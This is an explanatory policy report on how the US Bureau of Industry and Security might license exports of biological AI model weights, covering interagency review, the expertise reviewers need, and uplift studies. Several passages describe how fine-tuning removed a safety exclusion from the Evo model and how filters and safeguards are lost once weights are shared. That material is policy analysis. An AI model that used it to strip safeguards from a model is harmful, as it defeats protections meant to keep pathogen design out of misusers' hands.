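# Where the US Bureau of Industry and Security Gets Biological Expertise: Interagency License Review and Technical Advisory Committees

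## How BIS controls exports, and what licensing a biological model would mean

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, licenses exports of dual-use items, meaning goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. These range from machine tools and computer chips to cultures of dangerous viruses and the written know-how for growing them. BIS gets much of its technical judgment from outside its own staff. The Departments of Defense, State and Energy (the reviewing departments) may look at any license application BIS receives, and technical advisory committees, whose members come mostly from industry, advise Commerce on which items to control. Since 2024 some biosecurity researchers have urged the government to prepare export controls for AI models with dangerous biological abilities, but the licensing system has very little experience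 with items of this kind.

### The regulations and the control list

BIS gets its powers from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, explains in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) that Congress authorized the President to regulate exports, the President acts mainly through Commerce, and Commerce acts through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The EAR apply to exports from the United States, to reexports (shipments of the same item from one foreign country to another) and to transfers within a foreign country.

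Nearly everything made in the United States is subject to the EAR, and most of it is exported without a license. A license requirement usually comes from an entry on the Commerce Control List. Each entry has a five-character code, the Export Control Classification Number, whose first digit gives a broad category and whose letter gives the type of item (C for materials, D for software, E for technology). Entry 1C351, for example, covers human and animal pathogens and toxins. An entry describes the item in technical terms and lists the reasons for controlling it, such as national security or the spread of chemical and biological weapons. An exporter matches the item to an entry, then looks up those reasons on a chart of countries. If the chart marks the destination for any of them, the exporter needs a license unless an EAR license exception applies.

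Items that match no entry are labeled EAR99 and can normally be exported without a license. Part 744 of the EAR contains exceptions based on end use and end user. An exporter needs a license to ship an EAR99 item that they know is going to a biological weapons program, or to ship one to most of the foreign companies on BIS's Entity List.

### List decisions and license decisions

BIS makes list decisions by issuing rules that set which kinds of item need a license, and these rules bind every exporter. When an exporter applies for a license for a particular transaction, BIS makes a license decision by approving, denying or returning that application.

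In section 4814 of the U.S. Code's export control provisions, Congress told the President to rely on the secretaries of Commerce, Defense, State and Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and other agency heads. Their tasks include approving the criteria for adding items to the control list and the interagency procedure for amending it. In section 4815, Congress told Commerce to set up a licensing procedure in which the appropriate agencies take part, decisions come quickly, and applicants who are denied a license learn why.

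Drafting a list entry and reviewing a license application also take different expertise. Someone drafting an entry for biological models has to say which models are dangerous enough to include and which are ordinary research tools, in words an exporter can apply. Someone reviewing an application has to judge what one particular model would add to the abilities of one particular recipient. A virologist might be excellent at reviewing applications and have no idea how to draft an entry. Reviewers would also rarely see a model that isn't on the list, since its exporter has no reason to apply for a license unless part 744 applies to the transaction.

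### What it would mean to export a biological model

A biological AI model is trained mainly on biological data and may, for example, predict or design proteins or genomes. The biosecurity literature often calls these models biological design tools. A well-known early example is Evo, a 7-billion-parameter model released in 2024 that can propose new DNA, RNA and protein sequences. The parameters, or model weights, are the learned numbers that make up the trained model. They are stored in a file, and anyone with that file and suitable hardware can run the model.

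Exporting the weights therefore means sending that file to someone abroad, or putting it on a server from which they can copy it. The developer then loses control over how the model is changed or used. As a safety measure, Evo's developers had kept viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have nuclei, such as animals, plants and fungi) out of its training data. Within a month of the release, someone had fine-tuned Evo (trained it further) on the protein shells of adeno-associated viruses, which infect humans. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to NTIA RFC on Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models* reports the episode and concludes that a developer's decision to leave out a dangerous ability is "far from final" once the weights are public. Adeno-associated viruses are not known to cause disease, and gene therapists use them routinely, so the case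 is better evidence of how easily outsiders can change a model than of harm. A reviewer of an export of weights would still have to consider what the recipient could turn the model into, as well as what it can already do.

A user who queries a model on the developer's own servers receives an answer but not the weights. BIS has long drawn a similar line for computing power. In guidance quoted in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS advised that selling computing capacity falls outside the EAR because the provider ships nothing to the user. BIS has since departed from that position for advanced chips, but a control on weights alone would still leave open who may query a model.

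An export can also take place within the United States. If a company in Boston releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national who works there and is not a US permanent resident, the EAR treat the release as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. The rule covers technology and source code but not compiled software, so its effect on a biological model would depend largely on how BIS classified the file of weights. If the weights counted as technology, giving a copy to a foreign postdoc in an American laboratory could require a license. Foreign students and postdocs do much of the work in academic biology, so this requirement might matter more there than licensing for shipments abroad.

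The EAR do not cover most published information. Microsoft described the test as whether a model is "freely and publicly available without limitation on distribution", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Commerce Hears Arguments Favoring and Against Export Controls on AI Models*. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security counted Evo, RFdiffusion and RoseTTAFold, three of the leading biological models of early 2024, as fully open. A license requirement on the usual terms would not cover any of the three.

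### The legal position in late 2026

The Commerce Control List briefly had an entry for model weights. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, formally the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). Most of it concerned chips, but it also created entry 4E091 for the weights of certain advanced models. The E in the code means that BIS classified the weights as technology.

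BIS defined the entry by training computation, with a threshold of 10^26 operations, according to Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*. The control did not cover models whose weights anyone could download, as Akin's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* notes. It also excluded any closed model trained with less computation than the most advanced published one, so the effective threshold would rise as open models were trained with more computation. To decide whether a closed model qualified for this exclusion, a developer could rely on BIS guidance or, according to ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, on technical opinions from the Energy Department and the US AI Safety Institute, the Commerce office that has since become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). BIS had thus already looked outside the bureau for judgment about AI models,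 though on their training computation and not their biology.

A test of this kind suits the largest general-purpose models but tends to miss biological models, which are much smaller. Evo, with 7 billion parameters, was too small even for the 2023 executive order on AI, which defined dual-use foundation models as having at least tens of billions.

BIS anticipated some of the ways model weights can spread. AGORA's copy of the rule, *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), includes a provision that extends the control to models trained abroad on chips subject to the EAR and expressly covers fine-tuned and compressed versions. It also includes a warning to cloud companies that help a foreign-owned customer train a model above the control threshold. A control on biological models would have to address the same problems.

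Exporters had until May 15, 2025 to comply with the rule, but two days earlier Commerce announced that it would not enforce it and was rescinding it. The announcement did not amend the regulations. Commerce told GAO that the rule would stay in the Code of Federal Regulations until a new rulemaking removed it, and in its May 2026 decision GAO treated the rule as still legally in effect.

The formal repeal came in BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency considers public comments. The rule took effect on November 19, 2026, and BIS is taking comments until January 19, 2027. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists entry 4E091 among the provisions BIS removed, and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that BIS also removed the provision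 on foreign-trained models.

The changes that BIS lists in the November rule concern chips, data centers and chip designers, not biological models. BIS does cite the use of advanced AI to develop "more effective weapons of mass destruction" as one reason for limiting access to computing power. The control list has long included pathogens and the technology to produce them, and in January 2025 BIS added two kinds of laboratory instrument (Miller & Chevalier, *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update*, 2026). It is arguable whether the weights of a model that could design a listed toxin would count as such technology. A developer could ask BIS for a formal classification. Without one, a closed biological model looks like an ordinary unlisted item, which needs a license only if part 744 applies to the recipient or the use.

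### Who has proposed controls, and who has objected

The fullest public argument took place in early 2024, when the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), another Commerce agency, asked for comments on AI models with widely available weights. In March, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security proposed narrow export controls on models that make it much easier to bring back viruses that are extinct or exist only in laboratories, or to create new pathogens able to start a pandemic. It asked NTIA to determine which abilities would justify a control and whether equivalent models would be available from countries beyond the reach of US controls. It also suggested coordinating with the Australia Group, whose member countries align their export controls on chemical and biological items.

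The Center did not ask for controls "today", and it acknowledged that the evidence in the spring of 2024 was thin. A few small studies had found that people with access to leading language models were not significantly better at planning a biological attack than people with a search engine. For models like Evo, it knew of no published study. It argued that the models were improving fast, that automated laboratories were lowering the practical barriers, and that the government should have a policy ready before it needed one.

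The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, also favored controls that extended to model weights, for a reason unrelated to biology. It argued that Chinese laboratories could download models that US chip controls would otherwise stop them from training. It also saw a drawback, that cutting rivals off from American models might push them to build their own.

Most of the opposition was to broad controls. The Software & Information Industry Association warned that licensing all large models could hold back research "without leading to measurable improvements in risk mitigation". Microsoft wanted developers to stay free to release models on their own terms. A group of civil society organizations and academics cautioned against broad controls on general-purpose models. Much of this opposition would not apply to a control on a handful of dangerous biological models.

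A license requirement for biological models would have more trouble with an objection from G.S. Hans, a professor with Cornell Law School's First Amendment Clinic. He told Export Compliance Daily about *Bernstein v. United States*, in which a federal appeals court held that export restrictions on source code violated the right to free speech. The court later withdrew the opinion, but Hans noted that other courts had relied on its reasoning and expected any control on weights to face the same challenge. Exempting published models, as BIS did in 2025, lets a developer avoid the license by posting the weights online, where the people BIS worries about can download them. Restricting publication would invite a free speech lawsuit.

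NTIA recommended that the government monitor open models, collecting evidence on them and comparing it with set thresholds to determine when a change of approach is justified.

### The argument for relying on the existing channels

If BIS added an entry for biological models, it would have to decide license applications for them. The argument that it could do so using its existing advisers depends on four premises.

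1. A license decision on a biological model requires certain kinds of knowledge, about the biology, about the model and about the recipient.
2. The reviewing departments and the technical advisory committees hold that knowledge between them.
3. The knowledge can reach the file in time. In section 4815 Congress suggested about 30 days for a typical application.
4. The decision follows the knowledge once it is there.

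If all four hold, the current system could license biological models. The second and third are in tension, because the committees mainly advise on the list, and an expert on a committee may never see a license application.

There is already some reason not to take the fourth for granted. BIS (2026) announced the November chip rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale took as a sign of a split between agencies. Because that was a rule and not a license, it is only indirect evidence of how BIS treats technical advice on an application. But licenses can also be refused on non-technical grounds. Under section 4815, Commerce must deny any export that would do significant harm to the US defense industrial base, even if every biologist who reviewed the model thought it safe to export.

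## What a reviewer would need to know to judge a biological model

Judging an application to export a biological model takes four kinds of knowledge, which people tend to acquire in different careers:

- Biological threat assessment means knowing which biological results would help someone make a weapon, and which of the steps that follow are still hard.
- Capability evaluation means knowing how to test what a model can do, including harmful tasks, and how to read the result.
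- Machine-learning engineering, for this purpose, means knowing how a recipient could retrain the model or remove its safeguards, and which other models could take its place.
- Knowledge of the end user and end use means knowing who would receive the model, who funds and directs them, and whether they are likely to use it as they claim.

### An invented application

Suppose a US company has a model that designs proteins to bind to a chosen target, a common early step in the search for antibody drugs. The company trained it on public protein structures and several years of its own unpublished laboratory measurements. Customers normally use the model through the company's website, where a filter blocks requests involving certain dangerous pathogens.

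A laboratory at a foreign university now wants its own copy of the weights. It plans to design antibodies against respiratory infections and to train the model further on data it is not allowed to send abroad. Neither the university nor the laboratory is on the Entity List. Suppose also that BIS has added models of this kind to the Commerce Control List, so the company needs a license. Its application contains a description of the model, the company's own test results, and a letter from the head of the laboratory explaining the project and promising not to share the weights.

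| Question for the reviewer | Knowledge that answers it |
|---|---|
| Could the model's designs make a pathogen or toxin more dangerous? | Biological threat assessment |
| How much difficult laboratory work would still lie between a design and a weapon? | Biological threat assessment |
| Do the company's tests bear on harmful abilities, or only on drug design? | Capability evaluation |
| Would designs that score well on a computer work in a laboratory? | Capability evaluation and biological threat assessment |
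| Do the safeguards travel with the weights? | Machine-learning engineering |
| What could the laboratory make the model do by training it further? | Machine-learning engineering and biological threat assessment |
| Could the laboratory get an equally good model elsewhere? | Machine-learning engineering and capability evaluation |
| Who runs and funds the laboratory, and does it have ties to a weapons program? | End user and end use |
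| Does the project need the weights, or would access through the website do? | End user and end use, and machine-learning engineering |
| Who else could copy the file once it is there? | End user and end use, and machine-learning engineering |

### Which abilities would matter for a weapon

Drug developers want models that design binding proteins well, and so might someone who wanted to change how a virus behaves. A model that designs antibodies against influenza could also be misused to alter the virus's own proteins (Hanke, Rath and colleagues, 2026, *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology*). Since almost any good protein-design model has some harmful use in principle, the reviewer needs a way to tell the serious cases from the rest.

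*Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2025) lists model abilities that correspond to the kinds of laboratory experiment US policy already treated as dangerous, such as designing changes that help a pathogen spread or escape immunity. Pannu and colleagues would give priority to abilities that could help cause a pandemic, because they consider the harm from toxins and from pathogens that do not spread to be self-limiting. An export-control reviewer might rank the abilities differently, since states have made weapons from anthrax, which rarely passes from person to person, and BIS controls toxins as well as pathogens.

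Pannu and colleagues also recommend judging models by their abilities rather than by a list of named pathogens, since a model may help design something that is on no list. They accept that lists remain useful for controlling access to whole organisms, including through export controls. Entry 1C351 is such a list. A reviewer who has spent years checking shipments of cultures against it would have to learn a different way to judge a model.

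The threat assessor must also judge what happens after the design. The model outputs only a sequence, so someone still has to make the protein, test whether it works, and turn it into something that can cause harm outside a laboratory. Hanke and colleagues describe research in which biological models redesigned hazardous proteins so that they got past the software that DNA suppliers use to screen orders. Researchers who tested such designs in the laboratory found that the proteins were not active enough, and also showed that the software could be patched. A reviewer who knew only the screening result would have overestimated how dangerous the models were.

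Difficulties of this kind matter less when the recipient is skilled. In *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools*, Moulange, Langenkamp and colleagues (2023) expected misuse to come first from well-resourced and technically competent groups, such as state weapons programs or existing research facilities, because making and delivering a biological agent is hard. The university laboratory in the example has trained staff and equipment, so the difficulty of the work gives the reviewer little reassurance. The reviewer's judgment then depends on how good the model is and who works at the laboratory.

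### Reading the company's tests

The company's test results would probably show how often its antibodies bound to their targets. A reviewer could learn from them that the model does its intended task well, but very little about what it could do with a virus.

Most tests of harmful biological ability were written for general chatbots and don't carry over to biological models. An evaluator can give a chatbot an exam and mark its answers, but nobody can tell whether a protein would work by reading the sequence or structure that a protein model produces. According to *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026), safety tests for language models mostly judge whether text is harmful, and lack the structure predictors and toxicity classifiers needed to judge a sequence. Zakaria (2026), in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, a set of slides from RAND Europe, calls biological design tools "a different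 threat surface" from language models.

Specialist and general models also acquire dangerous abilities in different ways. Many specialist models have a single purpose that the developer chose at the start, as Hanke and colleagues note, while general models pick up abilities that nobody intended. This makes a specialist model easier to review on paper, because the company can say what it set out to build. Knowing the intended purpose helps less with large biological models that have many uses, or with a model that the recipient plans to retrain.

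Evaluators of specialist models have had to improvise. The developers of Evo 2, a successor to the Evo model, assessed it by reusing ProteinGym, a benchmark built to measure performance, which compares a model's predictions about mutations with laboratory results. An evaluator can run this test without making anything dangerous, but it doesn't show whether a new design would function. Finding that out requires making and testing the design, which risks an accident if the protein is dangerous. Pannu and colleagues report that the US government has therefore asked for "peaceful proxy" evaluations, in which a harmless task stands in for the harmful one. Someone with biological knowledge then has to decide whether the two tasks are similar enough.

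The reviewer would also need to know what score is too high. In 2025 Pannu and colleagues found no agreement among developers and policymakers on which risks mattered most, and called for thresholds set before testing, each tied to a particular response. RAND, an American research organization, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, have produced the nearest thing to a public rating. They assessed 57 leading biological tools and marked 13 as "Red", meaning high concern, according to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*. A reviewer could use the index to compare a familiar tool with others, but it would help less with an unpublished model that outside experts have had no chance to examine. Unless CAISI or another body tested the model before the deadline, the reviewer would be relying on what the company chose to measure.

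### What the recipient could do with the weights

The application mentions a filter that blocks requests about dangerous pathogens, but the filter runs on the company's server. If the company sends the weights, the laboratory gets the model without that filter and could remove any other filter that came with the file. Hanke and colleagues conclude that safeguards of this type work only while the model stays in an environment its developer controls. They also cite a survey of more than 1,100 biological models in which fewer than 1.5% had any safeguard against misuse, so many applications would probably involve models with no safeguard at all.

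Leaving hazardous data out of training is not a firm safeguard either, as the retraining of Evo showed. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) reports the same weakness in Evo 2. The university laboratory has told BIS that it will train the model further, so the reviewer has to judge a model that does not exist yet from a description of data that the company may never have seen.

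The effect of refusing a license depends on what other models the laboratory could use. Specialist models are cheap to train compared with general ones. Moulange and colleagues estimated in 2023 that training RoseTTAFold, a leading protein-structure model, would cost about $10,000 in rented computing. If a free model does nearly the same job, refusing the license would keep little from the laboratory and would lose the company a customer.

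The company's unpublished measurements might set its model apart, since nobody else can train on them. Hanke and colleagues would count a developer's exclusive access to sensitive pathogen data as an added risk, because an existing open model is then less likely to have the same ability. A machine-learning engineer could tell the reviewer how much the measurements improved the model, but a biologist would have to judge whether the improvement has any bearing on pathogens.

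### Who would receive the model

Licensing officers have the most experience with questions about the recipient. They would want to know who directs the laboratory, who funds it, whether it works with its country's military, and whether the request fits its past research. A laboratory that has published on respiratory infections for a decade is more convincing than one that took up the subject last year. Moulange and colleagues included customer checks among the seven measures they thought most promising for biological design tools.

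Companies and universities that review their own models often lack access to classified intelligence about a recipient, as Hanke and colleagues observe, and national security officials have few ways of sharing it with them. An interagency license review could use that intelligence directly.

But the usual methods don't work well for model weights. If BIS licenses a machine tool, an official can later visit the factory and see that it is still there. A visit to the laboratory could confirm that it has the weights, but not that nobody has copied them. Graduate students leave, often to work in other countries, and any of them could take a copy on a small drive, even if the head of the laboratory was sincere in promising not to share the weights.

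The reviewer could ask whether the laboratory needs the weights. Hanke and colleagues describe secure platforms that let researchers run their own code on a model or dataset without being able to take the model or dataset away. In the invented case, the laboratory's data cannot leave the country, so the platform would have to run there, outside the company's premises. An engineer would have to say whether such a platform could protect the weights from the university that housed it.

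### What each specialist would miss

If BIS sent the file to a virologist, she would know which viral properties a protein-design model might affect and how often promising designs fail in experiments. But she might mistake a filter that blocks dangerous pathogens for a safeguard on the export, when the laboratory would never encounter it. She might treat a poor test score as permanent, though the laboratory intends to retrain the model. She might also recommend refusal without knowing that a comparable model was free to download.

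A machine-learning engineer would be unlikely to make those mistakes. He would ask to see the training data and would compare the model with open ones on standard benchmarks. But if it scored 10% better, he could not tell whether the difference mattered for a pathogen, or whether the hard part of making a weapon was something the model could not help with. He might conclude that the export was dangerous because the model was the best of its kind, or harmless because it was only slightly better than the rest, without biological grounds for either conclusion.

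The licensing officer would know more about the university than about the model file. The officer might see a respectable laboratory with an ordinary project and approve the export as if it were a shipment of laboratory equipment. The officer could not tell from the letter that a narrower model would serve the project equally well, or that the extra training could change what BIS had licensed.

A team could pool its members' knowledge if they asked one another the right questions. The virologist has to think to ask where the filter runs, and the engineer has to ask what a 10% improvement would mean in a laboratory. Someone who has worked in more than one of these fields can think of such questions more easily. Hanke and colleagues write that reviews of biological models require knowledge of AI, biosecurity and national security, a combination they call "very scarce and hard to scale". They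 were referring to review boards at universities, companies and funders that would examine models before anyone trained them.

### How hard uplift is to judge

Even a reviewer with all four kinds of knowledge would have little evidence on uplift, meaning how much a tool improves a person's ability to complete a task. RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures*, which describes a 2025 Paris workshop of about 25 experts, reports that scientists and policymakers do not fully understand how capable the leading AI models are or how much biological harm they might make possible.

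The largest public trial in a physical laboratory tested general chatbots. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and chatbots from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory, with safety training but no instruction in the work. The staff assessing the results did not know which group each sample came from.

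The participants attempted five tasks that together modeled producing a virus from its known genetic sequence, using adeno-associated virus, which is used in gene therapy. The preregistered main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with chatbots did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference that could easily arise by chance.

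With only nine successes, the trial could not rule out a substantial effect. Hong and colleagues had planned it on the assumption that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the chatbot group would succeed. At the success rates they saw, they calculated that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Other results leaned towards the chatbots. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the chatbot group succeeded against 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. When the researchers pooled all five tasks after the fact, they estimated that chatbots made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would be a slight hindrance, to 2.62.

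Before the results came in, subject-matter experts and experienced forecasters predicted success rates of 12% without chatbots and 27% with them, both far too high. Novices also did much better than the researchers expected at growing cells, a skill people usually learn from a mentor, and much worse at assembling DNA. A license reviewer would be making the same sort of estimate of uplift, usually with less time and no trial to correct it.

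The trial can't show what a specialist design model adds. No participant was assigned one, and none needed one, because the task was to reproduce a known virus rather than design anything. The participants were also novices, whereas the people who would use the company's model already know how to grow cells and want help choosing which protein to make. A trial could answer the reviewer's question by giving trained protein designers a harmless target and comparing the proteins they make with the company's model to those they make with the best free one. Hong and colleagues caution against using their results to estimate worst-case risk, and note that newer models built for biology make fewer errors in analyzing sequences.

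The line between chatbots and specialist models is also becoming harder to draw, because chatbots can now operate the specialist tools. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, covers biological tools including large biological models, specialized analytical tools and parts of automated laboratory workflows. In *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)*, Cai, Jeyapragasan and colleagues (2026) tested how well 15 general models could use two such tools to redesign a viral protein, entirely on a computer. They split the work into a planning task and eight further steps, and ran each model ten times on each part. They withheld the name of the virus and the properties involved from the published paper.

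Seven of the 15 models, all from Anthropic and OpenAI, refused every task. Of the other eight, only Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored perfectly at least once on each of the eight steps. Cai and colleagues suggest multiplying the success rates at each step to estimate the chance of completing the whole job, which for Gemini 3 Pro comes to about 3%. That may overstate the model's ability, since the researchers supplied correct answers from earlier steps and had already installed the tools. But developers have since released stronger general models than any of the 15.

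Eleven human experts attempted three of the tasks without AI help. On average they scored 0.55 out of 1 for planning the work, against 0.88 for the two best-performing models overall, and 0.70 for choosing among finished designs, against 0.90 and 0.92. The experts matched or beat the best models at running the design tool itself, where the seven who met stricter requirements favoring hands-on experience averaged 0.94 and the four with only general qualifications in the field averaged 0.72. Four people are too few to prove much, but the gap suggests that a reviewer with a doctorate in a neighboring specialty might not know these tools well enough to judge them.

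Cai and colleagues did not test people working with the models, so their results do not measure uplift, but they do make a recipient's skill harder to assess. A licensing officer who found nobody with protein design experience on the university's staff list might conclude that the laboratory could do little with the weights, even though a chatbot could supply some of the expertise the staff lacked.

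### Judging a model by its training data

Because a model's abilities are hard to measure, a reviewer might look instead at the data used to train it. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes sorting biological data into five tiers called Biosecurity Data Levels. Level 0, which holds the vast majority of biological data, would be unrestricted. Level 1 covers general sequence and structure data on viruses that infect eukaryotes. The levels above it cover data that link viruses to particular properties, such as which hosts they infect or how easily they spread, and level 4 is for data on variants more dangerous than those found in nature, from virus families likely to cause pandemics. Access would become stricter at each level, and researchers could use the most sensitive data only inside secure computing environments.

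The case for the scheme is that what a model learns depends heavily on its data. Developers left viral data out of the training sets for ESM3, a protein model, and Evo 2, and both models did worse on tasks involving viruses. Hanke and colleagues adopt the tiers in their own proposal and add that identifying the data a model will learn from takes less subjective judgment than predicting what it will be able to do. In August 2026, RAND also recommended protecting biological datasets along with the tools themselves, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026).

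Bloomfield and colleagues describe the tiers as hypotheses to test. They assume that a model needs laboratory measurements of what viruses do, not just their sequences, before it acquires the most worrying abilities, but they acknowledge that several existing models predict viral fitness from sequences alone. If larger models can learn enough from sequences, which are mostly public already, the upper tiers would protect less than they appear to. The scheme would also cover only newly created data.

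The tiers would at least let the reviewer of the invented application ask which levels the company's training data belonged to, and an auditor could check the answer against the company's records. Public protein structures include viral ones, so the model would probably count as level 1, though the unpublished measurements might put it higher. Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board, with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics, to decide where the boundaries between levels lie. Researchers would be guaranteed a decision within a set time and could appeal it.

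The foreign laboratory's own data would be harder to deal with. If the laboratory has measured how respiratory viruses behave, those data might belong at level 3, and it could combine them with the model as soon as the weights arrived. US rules on new pathogen data would not normally apply to measurements a foreign university made in its own country. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that their framework will only work in the long run if every country with significant biological laboratories adopts similar rules. Until then, the reviewer would have to rely on the laboratory's description of its data and on someone who knew enough virology to notice omissions.

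## How an application passes through Defense, State and Energy

The company's application to send its protein-design model abroad would follow a procedure that President Clinton set out in Executive Order 12981 in December 1995. BIS applies the order through section 750.4 of the EAR. The government must decide an application or refer it to the President within 90 days of registering it. All the procedure's deadlines are in calendar days.

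### From registration to recommendation

BIS registers an application by entering it in its electronic licensing system, then has nine days to check it. In that time BIS can ask the company for missing information, return the application because the export needs no license, approve it, issue a notice of intent to deny it, or refer it to the reviewing departments.

A reviewing department can give up its right to see kinds of application that don't interest it, by sending BIS a delegation of authority, and the regulations tell BIS to decide without a referral "to the maximum extent possible". It would be surprising if a department waived its review of something as new and contested as a biological model. BIS may refer an application to other departments too, but they have no right to see one. (The order and the regulations still extend the right of review to the Arms Control and Disarmament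 Agency, which the government folded into State in 1999.)

The regulations also list each department's main concerns. Defense is concerned with items controlled for national security and regional stability, and with encryption. Energy is concerned with nuclear proliferation. State has a longer list, including missile technology, terrorism, crime control and sanctions. None of the three lists includes biological weapons, although a more general sentence mentions them as a shared concern.

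This looks more like a gap in the drafting than a decision to ignore the subject, because the same regulations provide for the Shield, an interagency group on chemical and biological weapons that State chairs. The Shield reviews applications for items that BIS controls for chemical or biological weapons reasons, and for other items when the country or recipient raises the same concern. A department may consult the group before making its recommendation. If BIS listed biological models and gave biological weapons as a reason for control, the Shield would cover every application. If national security were the only reason, it would cover only applications where the country or recipient raised concern, which might exclude the protein-design model going to an ordinary university.

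Each department has 10 days from the referral to tell BIS what information is missing, and 30 days to recommend approval, approval with conditions, or denial. A department that recommends denial must give its reasons and cite the supporting statute and regulation. If a department misses the 30-day deadline or doesn't support a denial this way in time, the regulations treat it as having no objection to whatever BIS decides. A department with nobody able to read the company's test results therefore can't hold up the license by saying nothing, and a reviewer who is uneasy about the model can't hold it up without connecting that concern to a rule.

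### When the clock stops

Several kinds of delay don't count towards the deadlines. The clock stops while the applicant answers a question and during any delay the applicant agrees to. It can also stop while the government checks the recipient, asks a foreign government to give assurances about how the item will be used, or consults other countries under an international arrangement. For some sensitive exports to states that the US designates as supporters of terrorism, BIS has to wait 30 days after notifying Congress.

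The check on the recipient, called a pre-license check, would matter to the university. BIS uses these checks to establish who the recipient is and whether the application describes it truthfully. The review clock stops for a check only if officials request it within five days of deciding they need one and finish analyzing the result within five days. Reviewers can take into account a foreign government's refusal to allow the check.

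An application can therefore take much longer than 90 days without anyone breaking a deadline.

### Who settles a disagreement

If the departments disagree, the application goes to the Operating Committee, and a department that loses there can appeal through two more bodies to the President. The table gives the last day each step can end if the processing clock never stops.

| Day | Step | Who decides |
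|---|---|---|
| 9 | BIS checks the file and refers it | BIS |
| 39 | Departments send recommendations | Each department for itself |
| 53 | Operating Committee | Its chair, after hearing the departments |
| 58 | Appeal from the Operating Committee | Any department, through a Senate-confirmed official |
| 69 | Advisory Committee on Export Policy | Majority vote of officials at about assistant secretary level |
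| 74 | Appeal from the Advisory Committee | The head of a dissenting department |
| 85 | Export Administration Review Board | Majority vote of the secretaries of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy |
| 90 | Appeal from the Board | The head of a dissenting department |
| No deadline | President | The President |

Commerce chairs all three bodies. The Secretary of Commerce appoints the Operating Committee's chair and heads the Board, and an assistant secretary of Commerce chairs the Advisory Committee. Representatives of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Central Intelligence Agency take part in the Operating Committee without a vote. The applicant can present information to the Operating Committee in person.

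The chair of the Operating Committee, whom Commerce appoints, considers the recommendations and decides most applications alone. The chair can therefore approve a license over the objections of the other three departments, which must then appeal or accept the decision. In the *Amendment to Executive Order 12981* (1996), Clinton made an exception for commercial communications satellites and the technology of the hottest parts of jet engines, which he put to a majority vote.

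Congress added another exception in 2018. Under 50 U.S.C. § 4822, the committee may also decide cases on emerging or foundational technology by majority vote, though it doesn't have to. BIS could well list biological models as an emerging technology. Defense, State and Energy could then outvote Commerce at the first stage, which would give more weight to whatever expertise the three departments have.

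### An account from the chair

Mi-Yong Kim, who chaired the Operating Committee from 2015 to June 2021, described its work in *Behind The Curtain At Commerce's Operating Committee*, published in October 2021 by Bass, Berry & Sims, the law firm she had joined. She was arguing against a proposal in Congress that she thought would let any one agency dominate the process, so she had an interest in showing that the existing process worked. But she is one of the few people who have described these closed meetings from the inside.

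According to Kim, only about 1% of applications reach the Operating Committee. Of the cases it decides, 5% to 10% go on to the Advisory Committee, and few reach the Board. If those rates had held in 2023, when BIS processed almost 38,000 applications, the Operating Committee would have reviewed roughly 380 cases and the Advisory Committee between 19 and 38. The 30-day review is therefore the only one the departments carry out for nearly every application.

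Kim describes what each department contributes to a review. Defense asks whether the export would strengthen the recipient country's military. Energy, whose technical strength is in nuclear matters, asks about nuclear weapons. State considers relations with the country concerned. Commerce can explain the economic cost of a denial, for example when the recipient would buy a similar product from a foreign competitor instead. Kim writes that all four would vote to deny a license that would help spread weapons of mass destruction, whatever the economic cost. Someone would need to establish whether a license for the protein-design model would do that, and she doesn't describe any department as having particular expertise in biology.

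Commerce's argument about substitutes would come up quickly in the invented case, since a free model might serve the laboratory nearly as well. A committee of licensing officials could not easily judge whether that was true. Kim notes that the committee sometimes invites other agencies to take part without a vote, including the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The government set up CAISI's predecessor inside that institute, so the committee has a precedent for hearing from people who test AI models. But the invitation would come after the departments had made their recommendations, when the chair had 14 days left to decide.

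Kim compares the chair to a judge who applies the law to agreed facts. Officials used to tell a department that disliked an outcome to get the regulations changed instead of asking for a decision that contradicted them. She writes that when she overruled Defense, either the facts did not support its recommendation or the recommendation did not meet the regulatory standard for a denial.

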